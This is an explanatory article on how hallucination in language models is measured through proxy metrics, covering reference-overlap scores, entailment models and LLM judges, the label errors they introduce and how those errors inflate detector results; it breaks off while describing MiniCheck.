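# Proxy metrics for hallucination in language models: reference comparison, entailment models, atomic-fact checking and LLM judges

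## What counts as a hallucination, and why is it measured indirectly?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text to write by repeatedly predicting the next word. The sentences in that text are not labeled true or false, so a model can learn to write fluently about a subject and still get it wrong. A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that is false, or that the source in the model's input does not support, although the output presents it as true or supported.

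Whether a false claim counts as a hallucination can depend on how confidently the model states it. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a hallucination-detection competition, told its annotators to count an invented claim as a hallucination when the model stated it as fact. If the model hesitated or admitted not knowing, they were to record a wrong answer as an ordinary error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements" and distinguishes them from abstentions, in which the model declines to answer.

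The definition contains an "or" because the term's meaning has widened. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied it to any part of a summary that the source document does not support. When people later began asking models questions without supplying a document, the term came to include factual errors. Both kinds of error are still often called hallucination, sometimes on the same leaderboard.

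### An invented example

The bridge, its designer and both texts below are invented. Suppose that someone gives a model this source and asks about the bridge:

> The Tarrow Bridge, designed by Ada Finch, opened in 1931. It is 412 metres long.

The model responds:

> The Tarrow Bridge was designed by Ada Finch and opened in 1913. It is 412 metres long and has carried trains since it opened.

The response contains four claims. The source supports the designer and the length. It contradicts the opening date, because the model swapped two digits, and it doesn't mention trains. Maynez and colleagues call an error like the date an intrinsic hallucination, since it misstates information that is in the document, and an addition like the trains an extrinsic one.

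The remark about trains may well be true. It could have appeared in the model's training text, and a reader who has only the two source sentences can't tell whether it is true. A claim can be unsupported by a particular text and still be true of the world.

The proportion of unsupported additions that are also false seems to have changed over time. In the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, so treating every unsupported addition as an error was rarely a mistake. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had experts annotate summaries from ten later models and label an addition "benign" if the passage did not support it but general knowledge, common sense or logic did. Depending on the model, a benign addition was the worst flaw in 5% to 21% of the summaries. Those shares do not carry over to everyday summaries, because the researchers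 chose hard cases on which automatic detectors disagreed, but they show that true additions are common enough to distort a count of errors.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness means that an output agrees with the source text the model received, and factuality means that it agrees with facts about the world.

Faithfulness and factual accuracy differ whenever the source is mistaken. Suppose the Tarrow Bridge opened in 1913 and the "1931" in the source is a misprint. A summary that repeats 1931 is then faithful but false, while the response above has the right date but is unfaithful on that point. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that claims water has a smell. By their rule, a model that summarises it with "water is odorless" hallucinates, even though the statement is true. Which property matters depends on the job. A lawyer who wants a summary of a witness statement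 needs the witness's mistakes left in, while someone who asks a chatbot when a bridge opened wants the real date.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and treats factuality as a separate problem. In one of its examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. That answer is wrong after the Paris games of 2024, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it is consistent with the training data. The distinction is useful to developers because outdated knowledge and invention need different fixes. It is hard to apply from outside because few people can search a model's training data, and *HalluLens* itself uses Wikipedia as a stand-in. Under the broader definition at the start of this section, the Tokyo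 answer is a hallucination because it is false.

Liu and colleagues try to reconcile the camps by asking benchmark designers to specify what they take as the truth, what the model could see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that answer a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering might not. Their rule counts only claims that are false by the specified standard and leaves out those whose truth is unknown. With the two-sentence source as the standard, the remark about trains would not count as a hallucination under this rule, although Maynez and colleagues would count it.

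The disagreement becomes exact in the notation of Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let R be the reference text and c any claim in an answer:

- By the faithfulness criterion, the answer is hallucinated if R fails to support at least one c.
- By the factual-correctness criterion, it is hallucinated if R contradicts at least one c, or if at least one c is a specific, checkable claim that is false.

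The response about the Tarrow Bridge fails the tests of both faithfulness and factual correctness because its date is wrong. If the date were changed from 1913 to 1931, the claim about trains would still make the response unfaithful to the source, but the response would be factually correct if trains do cross the bridge.

The definition of hallucination can change a published rate almost fourfold. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026), a company team's study of model-written medical notes, used a language model to look for hallucinations in notes from 100 doctor-patient conversations. When the model was told to flag everything that nobody had explicitly said, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it was told to accept reasonable medical inference and given medical terminology to consult, the rate was 9.1% on the same notes. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. Under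 the strict instructions, the model had flagged things like a probable ulcer diagnosis, which the doctor never named but any clinician would write down after hearing the symptoms.

### The grounding check and its substitutes

The most direct way to measure hallucination is a grounding check, in which a careful person compares every statement in an output with adequate evidence. For the Tarrow response, the checker would look for each of the four facts in the source and mark it as supported, contradicted or absent. That is enough to measure faithfulness. To measure factuality, the checker must also find out whether trains use the bridge and decide which sources to trust on that question. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, checked whether Wikipedia supports a fact, which avoids the harder question of whether the fact is true everywhere and for everyone.

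All this is slow and expensive. In that study, annotating one model-written biography cost about $4, so a test on a thousand biographies would cost about $4,000, and the expense would recur with every new version of the model. In *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) call human evaluation the gold standard but add that it takes time and resources and varies from person to person. Developers and researchers therefore mostly rely on four families of proxy metrics, which are cheaper automatic scores that stand in for the grounding check.

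In reference comparison, a program compares the output with an answer that someone wrote or approved in advance, either by counting shared words or by estimating how close the two are in meaning. This works only for questions that already have a reference answer.

An entailment model is a classifier that estimates whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Researchers also call this task natural language inference (NLI). To check for hallucinations, they use the source as the premise and the response as the hypothesis, so the method needs a source. A low score suggests a hallucination.

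In atomic-fact checking, a program splits the response into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each one against a searchable body of evidence, such as Wikipedia. The resulting score, factual precision, is the share of the facts that the evidence supports.

An LLM judge is a second language model that an evaluator prompts to decide whether the output is correct or supported. The judge needs to be a strong model, and the evaluator can also give it a source or a reference answer.

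In practice the families overlap. An atomic-fact checker, for instance, often leaves the verdict on each fact to a language model.

### How researchers test a proxy

A proxy is useful to the extent that it agrees with the check it replaces. Similar averages are not enough to show this agreement. The two averages for the medical notes are close, at 9.1% and 10.4%, but the software and the annotators may have objected to different statements. Researchers therefore have people label a set of outputs, run the proxy on the same set, and compare the two verdicts case by case. Human labels contain noise too, but they are the best standard available.

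Valjakka and colleagues did this with 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. People labelled each answer for factual correctness. The table covers the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. The proxy was an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with instructions based on the faithfulness criterion. The counts in the table are derived from the errors and rates they report.

| | People: hallucinated | People: sound | Total |
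|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucinated | 131 | 70 | 201 |
| Judge: sound | 3 | 96 | 99 |
| Total | 134 | 166 | 300 |

Precision is the share of the proxy's flags that are right, here 131 of 201 (65%). Recall is the share of real hallucinations that the proxy catches, here 131 of 134 (98%). The false positive rate is the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags, here 70 of 166 (42%). Recall alone would make this judge look excellent, even though its flags give a hallucination rate of 67%, compared with 45% by human count.

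The judge and people agree on 227 answers, or 75.7%, but some of that agreement is due to chance. If both had assigned labels at random while keeping their overall rates, they would still have agreed on 48.2% of the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (75.7 − 48.2) / (100 − 48.2) = 0.53. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Two people who independently labelled 300 of the answers reached a kappa of 0.81.

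Most of the 70 false alarms came from the mismatch of criteria. When Valjakka and colleagues told the same judge to look for factual errors instead, false alarms fell to 15, misses rose from 3 to 21, and kappa rose to 0.76. The judge still mislabelled 36 answers, but its estimated hallucination rate was now 43%, almost the human figure, because false alarms and misses largely cancelled out. A proxy can therefore get the rate about right and still be unreliable for individual answers.

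Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are. If the judge in the table keeps the same recall and false positive rate but is applied to a model that hallucinates in 5% of its answers, its precision drops to about 11%. This is because the judge still wrongly flags 42% of sound answers, which now vastly outnumber the hallucinated ones. Precision measured on an error-prone model can therefore greatly overstate the same proxy's precision on a better model.

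Sometimes people review only what the proxy has flagged. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a review of 606 flagged instances, of which 284 were true hallucinations, 235 were verifier mistakes, and the rest were attributed to differences between sources or versions. Precision was therefore 47%. Recall is unknown because the reviewers never see hallucinations that the proxy missed.

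Many proxies produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these, all the figures above depend on the cut-off the researcher picks. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated output a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 1 means perfect separation. Random scores give 0.5 on average, as Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* A good AUROC does not show where to put the cut-off, so it cannot by itself turn scores into a hallucination rate.

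Unlike the proxies above, some detectors rely on a model's own uncertainty. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that samples several answers to one question and measures how much they differ in meaning, without using a source or reference answer. Researchers usually validate such detectors against labels from the proxies, most often from comparison with a reference answer, so errors in the proxy carry over into the detector's reported accuracy.

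## What does comparing an answer with a reference answer detect?

Reference comparison tests whether an output resembles a reference answer instead of checking its grounding. An output that scores below a cut-off counts as a hallucination. The test uses no other evidence, so what it detects depends on how it measures resemblance and where the researcher sets the cut-off.

### Counting shared words

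The strictest measure is exact match, which gives an output 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 if it isn't. Token F1 gives partial credit. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used both to score answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Its scoring program drops punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", then counts the words that the output and the reference share, in any order. Precision is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the output. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

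Exact match marks many acceptable human answers as wrong. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's answers to the same questions, exact match was 77.0% and token F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches were harmless, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, calculates the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference. It does this separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also penalises outputs that are shorter than the reference.

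ROUGE-L belongs to a family of metrics that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for scoring summaries. It relies on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Let L(i, j) be its length for the first i words of the output and the first j words of the reference. L is 0 when either text is empty, and the program fills in the rest step by step:

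- If output word i and reference word j are the same, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1.
- If they differ, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

For an output of n words and a reference of m words, with L now the length for the two full texts, precision is L/n and recall is L/m. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2L / (n + m).

Suppose that the reference answer for the invented bridge is "Ada Finch designed the Tarrow Bridge, which opened in 1931." Here are the scores of three possible outputs:

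| Output | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Finch designed the Tarrow Bridge, which opened in 1913. | 0 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Ada Finch designed the Tarrow Bridge, which opened in 1931 and has carried trains since. | 0 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 1931; the architect was A. Finch | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.125 |

All three answers fail exact match. Every other measure ranks the answer with the false date highest and the only fully correct and supported answer lowest. The sentence with the wrong date matches nine of the reference's ten words in order, so its ROUGE-L score is 2 × 9 / (10 + 10) = 0.9. The short correct answer shares "1931", "the" and "Finch" with the reference, but in reverse order, so the longest common subsequence is a single word and the score is 2 × 1 / (6 + 10) = 0.125. The unsupported claim about trains lowers its sentence's score only slightly,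 because the sentence still contains all ten words of the reference.

### Comparing meaning with BERTScore

Word counts also miss synonyms, a problem Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) try to fix in *BERTScore*. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore uses a language model such as BERT to turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the surrounding text. The program scales all vectors to length 1, so the inner product of two vectors measures their similarity. With vectors xᵢ for the m reference tokens and yⱼ for the n output tokens:

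- Recall = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ), the average over reference tokens of the best match in the output.
- Precision = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ), the average over output tokens of the best match in the reference.

F1 is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Zhang and colleagues found that the score correlated better with human ratings of translations and image captions than earlier metrics did. But it is still an average over tokens. Nearly every token in the sentence with the wrong date has an identical match in the reference, so one wrong year can lower the average only slightly.

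Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range, so it is hard to choose a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling each score to (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score for random pairs of sentences. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change how the outputs rank.

### How a score becomes a hallucination label

To test a hallucination detector with AUROC, researchers need a yes-or-no label for every answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 was above 0.3. Others have used 0.5 or tried a range of cut-offs. *FUSE* (2026), which tests an uncertainty method for models that answer questions about images, still judges correctness at several ROUGE-L cut-offs.

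A cut-off of 0.3 is strict when the reference is short. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it, the score is 2 / (n + 1), which is above 0.3 only if the answer has at most five words. If a model is asked when the Tarrow Bridge opened and responds "The Tarrow Bridge opened in 1931", its correct answer has six words and scores 0.286, so it gets the label "hallucination". With a cut-off of 0.5, the answer can have no more than two words.

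This matters because the reference answers in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that many detector studies use, are mostly single words or very short phrases. Kuhn and colleagues found that their results held with other correctness measures, exact match and the overlap of single words. But those measures also penalise long answers, so the check could not reveal a bias that they all share.

### The labels against human judgement

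In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues tested how much damage such labels do. They asked two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (real Google queries), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. The models had to answer as briefly as possible, either with no examples (zero-shot) or after five examples of short answers (few-shot).

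Each answer received one label from ROUGE-L with the 0.3 cut-off and another from an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which was given the reference answer. The judge could also mark an answer as a refusal, and the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations even though a refusal makes no false claim. That choice matters most for Llama, which declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions in the few-shot setting.

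Three people then checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, agreeing with one another at a kappa of 0.799. The reported precision, recall and agreement allow only one set of counts. People found 70 hallucinations among the 200 answers, and the two proxies did as follows:

| | ROUGE-L below 0.3 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 167 | 91 |
| Hallucinations caught | 67 | 67 |
| Sound answers flagged | 100 | 24 |
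| Precision | 0.401 | 0.736 |
| Recall | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Agreement with people (kappa) | 0.142 | 0.723 |

Both proxies missed only three hallucinations, but they differed in their false alarms. ROUGE-L flagged 100 of the 130 sound answers. Janiak and colleagues write in one passage that ROUGE has high precision and misses many hallucinations, but their table and abstract show the reverse.

The researchers chose these 200 answers to study how ROUGE fails, and deliberately included many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. The sample is therefore not representative of Mistral's output, and the figures don't show how accurate either proxy is on ordinary answers.

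The gap is still large on the full datasets. Mistral's zero-shot accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% by ROUGE-L and 39.0% by the judge. Someone who read the ROUGE-L labels as a hallucination rate would report 92% instead of the judge's 61%.

The most common error was penalizing correct answers for their length. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model gave the year 1813 in a twelve-word sentence that also named Jane Austen. The reference was just "1813", so the answer scored 2/13, or about 0.15. Other correct answers failed because they used a different word from the reference, such as "elevation" instead of "relief". Some wrong answers also passed. The answer "23 episodes" scored 0.5 for a television season that had 24.

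### What the labels did to detector scores

Janiak and colleagues used both sets of labels to score six hallucination detectors. Perplexity, length-normalised entropy and semantic entropy use the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, while EigenScore, eRank and LogDet use its internal activations. The table gives their AUROC for Mistral's zero-shot answers to NQ-Open, along with the AUROC of a trivial detector that treats longer answers as more likely to be hallucinated.

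| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | LLM-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

The abstract reports a drop of up to 45.9%, which refers to the fall in perplexity's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage divides the difference by the lower score, while dividing by the original score gives 31.5%. Neither percentage conveys the loss very well, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

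This was the worst case for perplexity, and not every score fell. Averaged over the three datasets, perplexity scored slightly higher for Llama with the judge's labels than with ROUGE's (0.725 against 0.715), as did semantic entropy (0.760 against 0.751). EigenScore and eRank scored lower with the judge's labels for both models. The researchers had adapted eRank as a new detector themselves, and they acknowledge that ROUGE had made it look more promising than it was.

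With ROUGE labels, answer length alone predicted the labels better than any of the six detectors for Mistral on all three datasets in the zero-shot setting. This is expected, because the ROUGE-L formula marks long answers as wrong. EigenScore also correlated with answer length, at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so much of its apparent performance may have come from tracking length.

To isolate the effect, Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's outputs without changing the facts. On NQ-Open, the measured AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. It also rose on the other two datasets. Under the formula, repetition can cause a correct answer to be labelled a hallucination. One copy of the full ten-word reference for the Tarrow Bridge scores 1, but six copies score 2 × 10 / (60 + 10) = 0.286, which is below the cut-off.

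Answer length still predicted the judge's labels to some extent, because wrong answers tended to be longer. In the few-shot setting, the average length of several answers to the same question reached a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for EigenScore. Anyone who proposes a complex detector should therefore show that it outperforms answer length.

### Why shared length bias distorts the rankings

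Noisy labels alone cannot explain why the detectors looked better with ROUGE. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what labelling errors do to AUROC. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If, among truly correct answers and among truly wrong ones, the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, their result simplifies to

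measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.4, close to the values for ROUGE-L in the 200 checked answers. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.8 would then appear to score 0.59. Unrelated errors pull every detector's score towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the expected ranking stays the same as long as a + b is more than 1. These errors cannot push a good detector's score above its true value. If ROUGE labels inflate a score, the detector and the labels must be making related mistakes.

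Answer length can affect both the detector's score and the label used to evaluate it. Some detectors use the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so longer answers look more uncertain. ROUGE-L F1 also falls as answers get longer. A long correct answer can therefore get a high uncertainty score and be wrongly labelled a hallucination, so the detector's mistake is counted as a success.

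Santilli and colleagues tested seven correctness measures with eight uncertainty methods, using four models and four question datasets. Changing only the correctness measure changed which uncertainty method ranked first. Detectors based on length did well with labels from word overlap and text similarity, but ranked last with labels from language models.

Length seems to perform worse in that last result than in the findings of Janiak and colleagues. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which probably left less variation in length for a detector to use.

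They also had four people judge whether each of 450 answers from the model Qwen2.5-7B meant the same as the reference, and told them not to use their own knowledge. The kappas below therefore measure how well each metric recognises a matching answer, and an error in the reference would go unnoticed.

| Measure and cut-off for "correct" | Kappa with human checkers |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
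| ROUGE-L F1, 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1, 0.5 | 0 |
| Token F1, 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 |
| BERTScore F1, 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| ROUGE-L recall, 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| LLM judge | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another human checker | 0.83–0.86 |

The kappa of 0 arises because almost no full-sentence answer scores above 0.5 against a short reference, so nearly every answer gets the same label. ROUGE-L scores still contain some information. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 helps overall, but no single value suits every dataset. On TriviaQA, a cut-off of 0.1 gave kappas of 0.41 to 0.47, while 0.3 gave at most 0.09. On SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, 0.3 was much better than 0.1.

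Janiak and colleagues' data also suggest that much of the error comes from the cut-off. Ranking zero-shot answers by their raw ROUGE-L scores separated those the judge labelled correct from those it labelled incorrect with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. BERTScore did worse, at 0.769 and 0.730, even though it is designed to compare meaning.

ROUGE-L recall avoids the length penalty because it divides only by the length of the reference. A cut-off of 1.0 requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer in the same order. A model can therefore score 1.0 by hedging, since an answer of "1913 or 1931" contains the reference "1931".

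### Where word overlap still works

Santilli and colleagues point out that researchers first used these metrics on question-answering systems trained on the same kind of data as the references. These systems had learned to answer in the expected form, so a difference in wording more often meant a difference in content. A chatbot that has seen no examples of that form may answer in a full sentence when the reference is just "1931".

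Giving the model examples partly restores the agreement between ROUGE-L and the judge. With five short examples, Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open was 28.1% by ROUGE-L and 29.2% by the judge, compared with 24.2% and 43.2% without them. Perplexity's average AUROC for Llama was also nearly the same with either set of labels, at 0.783 and 0.784. Mistral's format was less consistent, and its few-shot accuracy on NQ-Open still differed widely, at 20.9% by ROUGE-L and 35.8% by the judge.

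A mismatch is more likely to be a real error when the answer is a date or a name, because there are few ways to reword one. When Rajpurkar and colleagues compared people's answers by token F1, names of people scored 95.4% and dates 93.9%, but verb phrases scored only 82.4%.

Partial credit is risky when a single word or digit decides whether an answer is true. If the model answers "23 episodes" and the reference is "24 episodes", exact match correctly gives 0, but ROUGE-L gives 0.5. Exact match is safer if the evaluator can make the model return only the number, date or name and list the acceptable variants in advance.

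## How do entailment models check a text against its source?

An entailment model needs no reference answer, because it compares the output (the hypothesis) with the source itself (the premise). It estimates the probability of each of three relations between them:

- Entailment: if the premise is true, the hypothesis is true too.
- Contradiction: if the premise is true, the hypothesis is false.
- Neutral: the premise leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

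The source for the Tarrow Bridge entails the claims about the designer and the length, contradicts the date 1913 and is neutral on the trains. The score is the probability of entailment. Because the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral add up to 1, a claim scores low whether the source contradicts it or merely fails to support it.

Entailment models learn from pairs of short texts that people have labelled. Two large collections are SNLI, which consists of image captions, and MNLI, which covers ten kinds of written and spoken English. A premise in these collections is usually a single sentence, while a news article has dozens. Much of the research on entailment scores is about how to apply these models to longer texts.

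### Why the first attempts failed

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, used entailment scores to choose among several generated summaries of a news article. They first tested five entailment models on 107 articles that each had both correct and incorrect candidate summaries. The summariser's own first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of these articles. Choosing by entailment score gave error rates ranging from 28.0%, with a BERT-based model, to 51.4%, which is no better than choosing at random.

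They then reranked summaries of 100 new articles with a model called ESIM, which had lowered the error rate slightly in the first test. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, because reranking replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. A difference of three summaries could easily be due to chance, but the earlier improvement did not recur. The BERT model, the most promising candidate, was not ready in time for this test.

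In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, McCann and colleagues checked each summary sentence against the whole article. They used one BERT model trained on MNLI and another trained on FEVER, a set of claims to verify against Wikipedia. On 503 summary sentences, the MNLI model reached a balanced accuracy of 51.5% and the FEVER model 52.1%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of sound outputs that a checker accepts and the share of hallucinated outputs that it flags, so a checker that gives every output the same verdict scores 50%.

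The 52% comes from two entailment models that Kryściński and colleagues trained themselves. They first removed all the neutral examples, so neither model was trained on claims that a text doesn't mention. Later papers cite the figure, somewhat inaccurately, as the result of off-the-shelf entailment models.

Their own checker, FactCC, reached 74.2%. It was trained on about a million artificial examples, which a program made by altering sentences from news articles. The program paraphrased sentences by translating them into another language and back, which kept them supported by the article, and made unsupported ones by adding a negation or swapping a name, number or pronoun.

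### Scoring sentence by sentence

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, attributed the failures to the size of the texts. In their example, a four-sentence article doesn't support the last sentence of its three-sentence summary. Given both texts whole, an entailment model assigned the summary a 0.91 probability of being entailed. When the same model compared individual sentences, the unsupported one scored at most 0.04 against any sentence in the article.

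Their method, SummaC, works as follows:

1. Split the source into M sentences and the output into N sentences.
2. Run the entailment model on every pair. Call the entailment probability for source sentence i and output sentence j Eᵢⱼ.
3. For each output sentence, keep the highest of its M probabilities, since one supporting sentence is enough.
4. Average these N maxima, since every output sentence should have support.

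As a formula,

score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ.

The response about the Tarrow Bridge has two sentences, and so does its source. The probabilities in the next two tables are invented.

| | "…designed by Ada Finch and opened in 1913" | "…412 metres long and has carried trains…" |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 (designer, 1931) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Source sentence 2 (412 metres) | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Maximum | 0.04 | 0.12 |

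The score is (0.04 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.08. That is rightly low, but it gives no hint that half of the response is sound. Each sentence joins a supported fact to an unsupported one, so both sentences fail. Splitting the response into its four facts separates them:

| | Designer | Opened in 1913 | 412 metres | Trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
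| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

An evaluator can now see which two facts lack support. But the average is 0.505, so the response would pass a cut-off of 0.5 even though half of its facts fail. Using the lowest maximum, 0.02, instead of the average would flag it. However, a single error by the entailment model could then fail a sound response.

SummaC reached an average balanced accuracy of 72.1% on six sets of news summaries with human labels, compared with 61.3% for a model trained on MNLI that processed each article and summary whole. A second version of SummaC scored 74.4%. It replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all M probabilities for an output sentence, which makes it less sensitive to a single unusually high probability.

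Splitting explains only part of the improvement, because the choice of entailment model also matters. Falke and colleagues had already used the same rule, taking the maximum score over source sentences and then averaging, with weaker entailment models. In Laban and colleagues' tests, splitting both texts raised accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3% with a model trained only on MNLI, but a model also trained on VitaminC reached 72.1% with or without splitting. VitaminC contains pairs of nearly identical Wikipedia sentences, one supporting a claim and the other refuting it, so a model trained on it has to learn to detect small differences.

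Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, compared more ways of splitting the text on the same six datasets. Comparing each summary sentence with up to 500 tokens of the article gave 76.4% accuracy, slightly better than the 75.1% for pairs of sentences. However, scores from sentence pairs correlated better with human ratings on one dataset, and some other entailment models did considerably worse with long premises. Splitting the summary into units smaller than a sentence lowered accuracy to 71.4% when the premise was a single source sentence.

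Glover and colleagues also learned from SummaC's developers that the published 72.1% relied on cut-offs tuned on the test data. Someone scoring a new model's output has no labels with which to tune the cut-offs.

### Results beyond news summaries

*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) tested the approach on a wider range of text. It combines 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and claims to verify, with human labels for whether each text agrees with its source. The table gives average AUROC over nine of them, leaving out two because SummaC's entailment model had been trained on related data. BERTScore and token F1 here compare the output with the source instead of a reference answer.

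| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Large entailment model, whole source | 0.815 |
| SummaC | 0.814 |
| Q² (question answering) | 0.807 |
| BERTScore | 0.714 |
| Token F1 | 0.638 |
| Average of the top three scores | 0.860 |

The large entailment model has 11 billion parameters and processed each source whole. It was trained on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a set of examples chosen to be difficult for earlier entailment models. A smaller version trained on the same data scored only 0.768. SummaC used a far smaller model and did as well as the large one, which suggests that splitting the source can partly make up for a model's smaller size.

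Q² picks out a phrase in the output, such as "1913", and generates a question that it answers, such as "When did the Tarrow Bridge open?" A question-answering model then answers the question from the source alone, here with "1931", and an entailment model compares the two answers. The source would give no answer to a question about the trains. The final score combines the results for all the questions, so one error among many correct details may barely lower it. In one *TRUE* example, a summary falsely reported that a French politician's wife had faced claims of working illegally, when the claims concerned pay for fake work. Most of the generated questions had the same answer in both texts, so Q² gave the summary a high score.

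Averaging the scores of the three best methods worked better than any one of them, because they often failed on different examples. In 85.2% of the cases where the average was right and at least one method was wrong, only one of the three was wrong.

### Small models trained for checking

General entailment data contains few errors of the kind that language models make, so developers have trained small models specifically to check claims against documents.

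Zha and colleagues (2023) built the training data for AlignScore from existing datasets. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), they converted data from seven tasks, including question answering and paraphrase detection, into 4.7 million pairs of a context and a claim. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and scores each output sentence against every chunk. It then averages the highest score for each sentence, as SummaC does.

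The conversion introduced errors. Question-answering datasets contain correct answers but often no wrong ones, so AlignScore's developers used a language model to generate some. Many of the generated answers matched the correct one but were still labelled wrong. Wang and colleagues cleaned the data and trained a different base model on about a tenth as much data. Across four benchmarks, the average AUROC rose from 0.796 to 0.823.

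*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) uses artificial examples that require a model to combine information from several sentences. In the first method, GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the fact that the Tarrow Bridge opened in 1931, the two sentences might be "The bridge opened a year after the town hall" and "The town hall opened in 1930". GPT-4 then writes a supported example, which is a document containing both sentences, and an unsupported example, which omits one of them. GPT-4 also checks whether the remaining information still supports the fact, and those cases are discarded.

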